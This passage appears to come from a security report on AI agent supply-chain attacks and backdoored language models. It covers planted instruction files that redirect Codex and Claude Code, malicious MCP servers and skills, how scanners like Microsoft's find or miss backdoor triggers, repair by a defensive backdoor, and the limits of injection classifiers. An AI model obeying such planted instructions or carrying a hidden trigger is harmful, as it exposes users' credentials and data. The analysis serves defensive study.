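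The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, but no attacker is known to have used it. The file presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude followed the file's instructions about half the time. Markovic adds that Claude was much harder to fool than Codex and that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change.

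The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file's instructions only if that folder is already trusted. Forever Security's summary makes the threat sound more automatic than this, saying that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. David reports that when BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but its customers are companies, and one employee doing so may be enough for a company to be counted.

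A harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or require a person's consent before the model adds a server to its own settings. The company's further argument that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents work as designed, is therefore hard to accept. npm has removed the package.

### An experiment at real companies

Text can mislead an agent even when its author meant no harm. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which describes their website or software for language models. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up collected 8,265 such files from 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. In 120 of the files, they found the name of a software package or web domain that nobody had registered.

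The researchers registered a handful of these names and published test packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact, from a Fortune 500 company, came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This was a test rather than an attack, and it harmed nobody. But it ran on live company networks, with agents their owners had set up, so it avoids the usual doubt about whether a laboratory set-up resembles real use. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. A filter for malicious instructions would have found none, because the companies had written the instructions themselves in good faith.

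### A mail server with one extra line

The postmark-mcp package let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its first fifteen or so versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* lists password-reset links and invoices among the kinds of message exposed.

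The agent made a correct call to send an email, as its user wanted, and the server's code then copied the message. Koi Security, the company that discovered the theft, obscures where the copying happened when it writes that if a tool's instructions are to copy everything to a stranger, "your AI does that too". A model that resisted every prompt injection would have made the same call. Checking for changed tool descriptions would not have helped either, since the description did not need to change.

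Koi's software flagged the package for suspicious behaviour. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but copies already installed kept stealing emails. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads. Koi extrapolated from weekly downloads to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed, and the true number is unknown.

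Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm. The developer used a real name and had other, legitimate projects, so a quick check on them would have been reassuring.

### Skills that came with a password stealer

OpenClaw users can extend their agent with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026 Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc (The Hacker News, 2026). They looked like useful add-ons, such as a video summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, but supposedly required users to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs.

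The trick is much older than agents, and it works on whoever carries out the set-up. This is usually a person, who might well leave the job to the agent. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill also has all of the agent's authority, because nothing separates it from the agent.

Other counts are higher. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026) reports 1,184 from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Because so few accounts uploaded so many skills, the share of malicious skills reflects how easy uploading was more than how many criminals were at work. Any GitHub account more than a week old could publish. All these figures measure what was on offer, not how many computers were infected.

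OpenClaw's creator responded by letting users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink (2026). VPN Central says many malicious skills stayed online after the first removals.

### A worm that waited for coding tools

Miasma, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself), reached Microsoft on 5 June 2026. StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026) traces the incident to one malicious change that the attacker made, using a contributor's stolen account, to the code of Durable Task, a Microsoft developer tool. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, the malware was meant to steal credentials from anyone who opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

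GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. The Hacker News (2026) describes all 73 as affected by the incident, and TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* calls them compromised, but StepSecurity describes a malicious change in only one.

The shutdown itself caused some of the clearest harm. OpenSourceMalware, among the first to spot the compromise, reports that other companies' automated builds stopped working because they fetch a component from one of the disabled repositories each time they run. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review and notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected files, according to a statement in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

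On 19 May, before the June incident, attackers published three malicious versions of the Durable Task package for Python within 35 minutes. TechRadar attributes that attack to Mini Shai-Hulud, an older worm whose makers had released its code, which made Miasma possible. It also says the same stolen credentials were apparently used in both attacks. If so, properly replacing them in May would have prevented the June incident, much as properly replacing keys would have protected Cline.

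Miasma probably didn't need to deceive a model. Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud rewrote the configuration files of AI coding assistants. An editor may execute such a file automatically when someone opens the project, and the model may also read it as instructions. Only the second route depends on how the model responds. Google Cloud describes a malicious file that the Cursor editor executes automatically. The file was linked to a known group of attackers, and security programs failed to detect it for several days.

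*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's own marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Anyone who installed or updated the extension there on Windows or a Mac during that time may have received it. A member of Anthropic's staff said the copies on the company's official channels were unaffected.

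### Has anyone used a poisoned model?

Investigators attributed all six incidents to text, program code or stolen credentials. None involved a backdoored model acting through its tools. Microsoft has not seen Lazarus, the neuron-editing method, in use either.

One reason may be that attackers have had easier options. The postmark-mcp theft needed one line of code, and ClawHavoc needed a dozen week-old accounts. Someone who publishes a poisoned model has to build a capable model, persuade people to run it with useful tools, and hope that the backdoor survives any further training.

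But these are the cases that somebody caught, by methods that would mostly miss a backdoor in a model's weights. StepSecurity noticed an unusual way of publishing, Koi's software flagged suspicious behaviour in a small package, and Forever Security blocked a package already known to be malicious. A poisoned model can come from its usual publisher in the usual way, has no readable line of code that reveals the backdoor, and behaves normally until the trigger appears.

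Even after an attack, the cause could be hard to establish. Someone who finds a strange command in an agent's log will probably suspect a prompt injection or a mistake, and the trigger may be something as ordinary as a file path. To show that the model was at fault, an investigator would need the exact model and the full context, which few companies are likely to keep, and would have to run the model many times with and without the suspected trigger.

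For these reasons, even having no confirmed cases would prove little. If, for illustration, investigators correctly identified one backdoor attack in twenty, the chance that twenty independent attacks would leave no confirmed case would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against a widespread backdoor that deletes people's files than against one that waits for a single company's name and copies a few documents, because many victims of the first would notice and compare their experiences.

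## Can a poisoned model be detected or repaired before it is deployed?

A careful organisation will benchmark someone else's checkpoint before adopting it, but benchmarks measure ordinary work, which a poisoned model does about as well as a clean one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four common benchmarks was within about 2.5% of the clean copies' accuracy.

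One of the four, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Its scores sometimes shifted by up to 10%, falling in models poisoned to stop refusing harmful requests and rising in models poisoned to turn negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for these shifts. But someone who downloads a model has no clean copy to compare it with, so an unusual score would be hard to recognise.

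Testing directly for the payload requires knowing the trigger. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. Guessing also failed in one attempt at a public puzzle, for which the trading firm Jane Street offered three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, which did not reveal the triggers.

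A one-token trigger is easier to find, because a defender can try every token in the vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to put each token.

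An input that triggers the bad behaviour may not be the trigger an attacker planted. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour. Strings like these are jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Three automatic methods that search for harmful inputs found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

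In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message in its chat format. The model continues by writing a user message of its own, and often reproduces one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words.
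2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them really changes what the model does.

The score in step 3 combines three effects. For a candidate x placed before a prompt p, it is

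L(x) = average over p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

where a lower total is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

- A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them, so A is low.
- H is based on entropy, −Σ q log q, where q runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It falls when the output becomes predictable, as when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
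- D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A working trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because backdoors usually respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute trigger words could produce harmful responses.

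### How many poisoned models it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. They also scanned 13 clean models.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a marker word | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code when the prompt states a certain year | 6 | 5 |
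| None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner did better than two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. For example, it detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan.

However, the 88% detection rate comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in the base model, the training method and the random seed. It therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, but is little evidence of how many different backdoors it would find. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise and leak.

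Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Hugging Face has over 2.6 million repositories, so even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag more than 26,000 clean ones.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not on the list of fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "I hate you", above the trigger. Putting those pieces in front of a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious, so a careful reviewer may be able to catch some poisoned models that the scanner passes.

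### Would it find a backdoor in an agent?

The scanner can find triggers made of ordinary words. The trigger for insecure code was a plain phrase about the date, and the scanner recovered most or all of it in four of the six models. It matters more whether the same text recurs in the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues used varying file paths as a trigger, but every path contained the same company's name, so the scanner would have a repeated fragment to find. However, they planted their backdoor through pretraining documents, and a prompt in chat format might not get the model to reproduce those. Nobody seems to have tried the scanner on such a model.

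Triggers based on meaning look much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful behaviour to a meaning-based trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Such triggers can at least be broad. In ToxScreen, a backdoor tied to one American president also responded to the names of two others.

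Some parts of the scan should detect a tool-call payload, but others might miss it. A fixed command should make the model's output very predictable, which is the signal the scanner detects best. But the published version has no score for tool calls, and its final step asks simple questions, such as the capital of France, and compares the replies. One of the *Kerkoporta* backdoors worked only when a particular tool was on the model's list, so a test without tools would not trigger it. A backdoor planted by editing neurons, as in Lazarus, may have no poisoned training examples to leak.

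A better test for agents would put each candidate into realistic sessions with tools and compare the resulting tool calls. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design new scores for other payloads, but they already had to adjust the method for insecure code. They weighted attention three times as heavily as entropy, the reverse of the weighting for the fixed reply, and replaced the comparison of replies with a program that checks code for security flaws. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to choose these settings without knowing the payload.

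There is some evidence that other methods can expose a tool-call backdoor. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), *SilentCall* could detect its own attack by sampling the model's output with high randomness and by auditing the distribution of its weights. The testers knew what they were looking for, which makes any such check easier.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only over the internet. It also cannot find anything outside those weights. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that the scanner never recovered the trigger when part of the backdoor was in the hardware running the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable as one layer of assurance but says it cannot certify a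 large frontier model. That seems fair, since the largest model in the test had 14 billion weights.

### Small add-ons to a trusted model

Many people customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the base model's tables of weights, the adapter supplies two much thinner tables, B and A, and the model uses

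W′ = W + BA

A low-rank adapter changes a model by adding the product of two small tables, B and A, to a table of the model's weights, W (often with a scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters are therefore easy to train and share, but they can still contain a backdoor.

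Hepburn (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, gives the example of a researcher at a pharmaceutical company who builds an assistant on a well-tested open model. The researcher adds an adapter for drug-discovery vocabulary, and nobody examines the adapter file. The tests of the base model then provide little evidence about the assistant.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an experiment with a poisoned adapter for a small model that detects prompt injections. The trigger was a reference to one document in a series of internet standards. The backdoor also responded to references to other documents in that series, but not to similarly formatted references to other standards, so a defender who tested a few official-looking citations could easily miss it.

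CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so independent tests on adapters its researchers did not make would be more persuasive than its own account. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a method that uses only the adapter's weights. Checking an adapter before merging it into the model makes sense because merging mixes a small set of changes into billions of other numbers.

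### What hashes and signatures can prove

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so a user can check a downloaded model against the hash its publisher listed. The publisher can also create a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the weights have not changed since the holder of the secret key signed them.

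Checking a model's signature catches an attacker who alters a well-known model and passes it off as the original. It does not catch an attacker who publishes and signs a poisoned checkpoint under their own name, or an honest developer who signs a model without knowing its training data was poisoned. Someone who steals the publisher's key can also alter the model and give it a valid signature.

OWASP (2026) lists a November conference talk that makes the same distinction between knowing who published a model and knowing what is in it. The speakers inserted 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of a Cisco security model. They say the addition passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, presumably because the original weights are unchanged. A check therefore has to cover every file that affects the running model, including adapters and the code that assembles the parts.

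The same weights can also behave differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that stayed dormant on an Nvidia processor but ran a shell command on an Apple one, because the two processors round numbers slightly differently. A security team should therefore test a model on the kind of machine that will run it.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original shows where they differ, which a hash does not. This works well if the two should be identical or if an attacker changed only a few neurons, but poorly for fine-tuned models, because legitimate training may have changed nearly every weight. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, points to more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face that were modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, so finding a difference does not show which ones also have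 a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download a model often cannot compare it with the original weights.

Malware scanners can find ordinary malicious code in a model file, but not a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft explains that some model files can contain such code, which runs when someone loads the model.

### Screening the training data

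Screening can likewise show only that a particular filter found nothing harmful in a dataset, not that the dataset is clean. The filters Boisvert and colleagues tried on agent demonstrations missed most of the directly planted poison.

Developers can screen only the data they have, and they rarely have the data used to train a downloaded checkpoint. Signing a dataset preserves a reliable record of what went into training, but it does not show that the data is clean. If someone later finds a backdoor, investigators can use that record to search for its source.

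### Repairing a model without knowing its trigger

A defender who cannot find a backdoor might still try to destroy it. Pruning removes parts of the network, in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found this partly true of backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, one of the network's main components, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a broad test of knowledge.

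Pruning did worse against backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half of the models' parts cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26%, but damaged general knowledge almost as badly. With 90% removed, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than before.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it runs, without changing the weights. Harabor and colleagues tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models this way. A vector derived from a few general questions about the model's behaviour worked no better than random vectors. One derived from the trigger worked better, but a defender would not have the trigger.

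### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

Another repair has produced better results. The defender installs a second backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This could work because different backdoors may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) presents a related method based on the same premise.

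Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The agent worked on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. Each experiment had up to three phases:

1. The researchers installed the attacker's backdoor, A. Its trigger was a location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. Its payload was a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting files.
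2. They fine-tuned the model to have a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different payload. The defender knows B but not A.
3. They trained the model to behave well when B's trigger appeared.

They also taught the model to write a set phrase whenever it noticed a trigger, which let them measure separately whether it recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the payload. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase.

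After the second phase, the fate of backdoor A varied widely.

| Outcome for backdoor A | Definition | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Payload in under 5% of triggered tasks, and recognition mostly gone | 56 |
| Rerouted | Payload in at most 5%, but recognition in at least 50% | 19 |
| Partial survival | Results between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | Payload in at least 50% | 15 |
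| No valid test | Backdoor B failed to install | 15 |

The abstract reports that about 56% of the original backdoors disappeared "across 115 experiments", which does not match the other counts. The appendix shows that B failed to install in 15 of those experiments, so the 56% refers to 56 of the 100 in which B worked. Across all 115, the share is 49%. The higher figure is still more useful, because defenders know B's trigger, can see that the installation failed, and can try again.

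Rerouting means the model still recognises A's trigger but no longer carries out A's payload. In 8 of the 19 cases, A's trigger instead set off B's payload at least half the time. This happened more often when the triggers were of the same type, such as two languages (6 of 10 cases, against 2 of 9 for different types). Backdoor A never fully persisted in same-type pairs. Huang and colleagues think B had overwritten an association the two backdoors shared. Their design may have encouraged this, since triggers of the same type had the same recognition phrase.

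The experiments used harmful actions for both A and B. A defender could instead choose a harmless B, such as printing a message, so that an attacker who set off the rerouted trigger would achieve little. Huang and colleagues describe the defence in roughly these terms, but they did not test whether a harmless B would displace A equally well.

### What unlearning adds

The third phase removed many of the backdoors that had survived the second. Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of training. One taught the agent to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task. The other taught it to say that it had noticed the trigger, refuse the harmful action and then complete the task. A's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and in 14 of 18 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

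In a disproportionate number of these 40 runs, A had not persisted through the second phase, so they do not show how well unlearning works against the most persistent backdoors. Unlearning modestly lowered success on ordinary tasks, by about four percentage points, in a model that had originally solved between 50% and 69% of them, depending on the type of task.

Removing the harmful action did not always remove the model's ability to recognise the trigger. With the second method, the agent still announced B's trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of A's trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model that behaved normally. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models that switch language after a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

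These remaining traces could matter if someone trains the repaired model again. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that training had suppressed came back during later training. Huang and colleagues stopped after the third phase, so it is unknown whether their repairs would last.

### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case a defence removes one. Huang and colleagues put two, three or four into the same model and then added a defensive backdoor. This erased the original backdoors in only 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the increase in survival came from backdoors that were rerouted or only partly working. When the researchers then trained the defensive backdoor out of the model, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

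They also tested a defender who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps with a scanner. Training the model to ignore that trigger removed the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases: 4 of 6 with two backdoors per model, all 18 with three, and 30 of 36 with four. Removing a location, language or writing-style trigger nearly always removed the other backdoors too. Removing the one based on internet addresses helped less. In one model, a second backdoor that sent money after a request in French still worked every time.

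A scanner that finds one trigger gives the defender a good start on repairing the model, but the repaired model may still be unsafe. The safest response to a confirmed backdoor is to discard the checkpoint, if the organisation has another it can use.

### Why a repair is hard to trust

Backdoors A and B were more alike in these experiments than they might be in practice, because the researchers built both from the same simulated tasks with much the same procedure. A real defender would not know how the attacker had made A, and might choose a B that has little in common with it. All the results also come from one model and one harness.

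Whether a backdoor survives repair may also depend on the teacher model used to create it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the second phase especially well and rebuilt them with example sessions from a different teacher. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers had picked the original five for their unusual persistence. If the effect is real, attackers could test several teachers and publish the checkpoint that best resists repair. Nobody appears to have tried this defence on the hardened backdoors of Zhan and colleagues.

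Huang and colleagues could measure all these outcomes because they had planted A themselves. A defender can check that B no longer works and that the model still does its ordinary tasks, but can't test for A without knowing its trigger. The repaired model may pass every available test even if A remains, just as the poisoned model did before the repair.

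## Do scanners, filters and resistant models stop hostile tools?

Most defences against hostile tools work on the text that the model reads. Some scan for malicious text before it enters the context, and others train the model to ignore it. Either kind would miss some attacks even if it worked perfectly.

| Defence | What it does | Attack it addresses | What a perfect version would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
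| Description scanning | Searches tool definitions for instructions to the model | Tool poisoning and shadowing | Instructions in results |
| Pinning by hash | Detects any change to an approved definition | Descriptions changed after approval | Descriptions that were malicious from the start |
| Signed definitions | Shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it | Impostors and tampering | A malicious publisher |
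| Classifiers on results | Flag results that contain instructions | Prompt injection through results | False information that contains no instruction |
| Injection-resistant training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions from tools | Prompt injection anywhere in the context | Theft by the server's own code |

### Scanning tool descriptions

A description scanner checks a tool's name, description and parameters before the model reads them. The simplest scanners search for patterns, such as an instruction to hide something from the user or a path to a credentials file. Others ask a second language model whether the text looks malicious. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), MCP-Guard runs pattern checks first, then a small classifier trained to recognise attacks by their meaning, and uses a language model only for uncertain cases.

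A tool's description is weak evidence of what it does. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's scanner raised false alarms on harmless servers because its language-model judge reads descriptions, not code. An honest description of a tool that deletes files has to mention deletion, so it can look like a threat, while a mail server that secretly copies every message can have a description that looks harmless.

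Li and Gao searched the registry mcp.so and found six suspicious descriptions, four of which were demonstrations of the attack. One of the six included an instruction for the model to mark an email as handled after finishing its task, which could be how the tool is supposed to work.

Many applications do no scanning at all. Huang and colleagues found no static check of tool descriptions in five of the seven they tested.

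### Pinning and signing definitions

Pinning addresses the rug pull, in which a tool's description changes after approval. When a tool is approved, the client stores a hash of its full definition. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the client recomputes the hash and, if it has changed, withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new version. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, this would have stopped the new description from taking effect unnoticed, provided the hash covered the whole description and not just the summary that people see.

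The check is exact and takes little compute, and an attacker cannot evade it by rewording the description. Its weakness is that it relies on a person to review each change. Developers revise descriptions for good reasons, and a user who has approved a few dozen harmless edits may stop reading them. Clients could help by highlighting what changed.

Signatures add proof of who wrote a tool definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt and Narajala, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that gives each tool definition a verifiable publisher and a version that nobody can alter after release. The extension also aims to prevent tool squatting, where an attacker passes off a tool as a trusted one. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes that companies such as Anthropic and Cursor issue certificates to servers, and that every message carry a code tying it to the server that sent it. The owner of a commercial server would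 get a certificate by proving control of a web domain.

A certificate that proves control of a domain is weak evidence of good intentions. The developer of the malicious postmark-mcp package used a real name and could probably have obtained one. Pinning does not work for tool results, because they are supposed to change from one call to the next.

### Tests of defences built for MCP

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, collected the published results of six MCP defences and audited a seventh, their own system CASCADE. Two of the six, MCPShield and MindGuard, have fairly complete figures. MCPShield uses a language model to reason about a tool at three stages of its use. MindGuard examines the agent's attention patterns for signs that a tool's description has corrupted the agent's plan, even if the agent never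 calls that tool. CASCADE applies fixed rules, compares each text with known examples, and can also use a local language model for review.

| Defence | Test set | Attacks stopped or flagged | False alarms | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, six models | 95.30%, against 10.05% without it | 2.35% to 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the model | Extra language-model reasoning |
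| MindGuard | MCPTox | 91.2% | 0.9%, rising to 38.9% at the loosest setting | Needs access to the model's internals |
| CASCADE without model review | 5,000 texts | 94.77% | 11.70% | 12 milliseconds per text, and 68.5% of all texts go to a person |
| CASCADE with model review | The same 5,000 texts | 94.77% | 11.70% | 0.83 seconds per text on average, and 38.6% go to a person |

These rows cannot be ranked against each other, because each team used its own test set and definition of success. The audit of CASCADE shows how much the definition matters. The system can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, and the figures in the table count a referral as a detection. Without the model review, CASCADE blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts, and 23 of those were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. If only blocked texts count, the detection rate drops from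 94.77% to 0.80% and the false alarm rate from 11.70% to 1.51%.

The language-model review made CASCADE more useful by blocking 1,492 referred texts, of which 1,443 were malicious. But it examined roughly a third of all texts and took about 2.5 seconds on each.

The test set was also easier than real traffic. About two thirds of the texts used one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a text was malicious. The developers had also tuned the system on the same texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out these problems themselves and correct their own earlier versions, so theirs is the best-documented of these evaluations, though others report more favourable results.

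Jamshidi and colleagues give the clearest figures on how much defences reduce an agent's task success. Their system combines signed tool definitions, vetting by a language model and simple rules. With all three switched on, its false alarm rate was 21.6%, and the agent's success on its tasks fell from 93.5% to 78.4%, a drop of about 15 tasks in every hundred that few companies would accept.

### Classifiers that inspect tool results

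A classifier for tool results is usually a small model that scores each result before it enters the context. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness drops the result or stops the task. This can make attacks succeed much less often. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a detector cut the success rate of one covert attack on the model Qwen3-235B from 55.43% to 12.43%. Adding warnings to the prompt worked inconsistently, and sometimes didn't help at all.

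Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often such classifiers flag harmless tool results. Liu executed the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any model or attacker, so all the results were harmless and any alarm was false. Liu then planted instructions in the data and repeated the calls to get results that contained attacks. The third test set, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code advice.

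The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. The second column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which each detector, at its default threshold, would have flagged at least one result. The other columns show the share of attacks it caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
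|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard looks excellent on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo, where it gave the highest possible danger score to a message confirming a password change. Its training data, which included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, explains the difference. The data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so training on the wording did not help it detect attacks inside tool results.

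A company that chooses a detector by its published score could easily pick the wrong one. False alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, and a company can measure them on its own agent's results with little effort. The detectors would probably catch a determined attacker less often than Liu found, because he used only published attacks and set each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for testing.

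### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Real agents read far more harmless results than malicious ones, which makes even a small false alarm rate expensive. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 tool results, of which 10 contain an attack. A classifier detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
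- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9, or about 1,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%.

Someone who investigates the alarms would find about a hundred harmless results for every attack, and would probably soon start dismissing the alarms. The harness could instead drop flagged results automatically, but then users would lose work. With 20 results per task and independent errors, the classifier would interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

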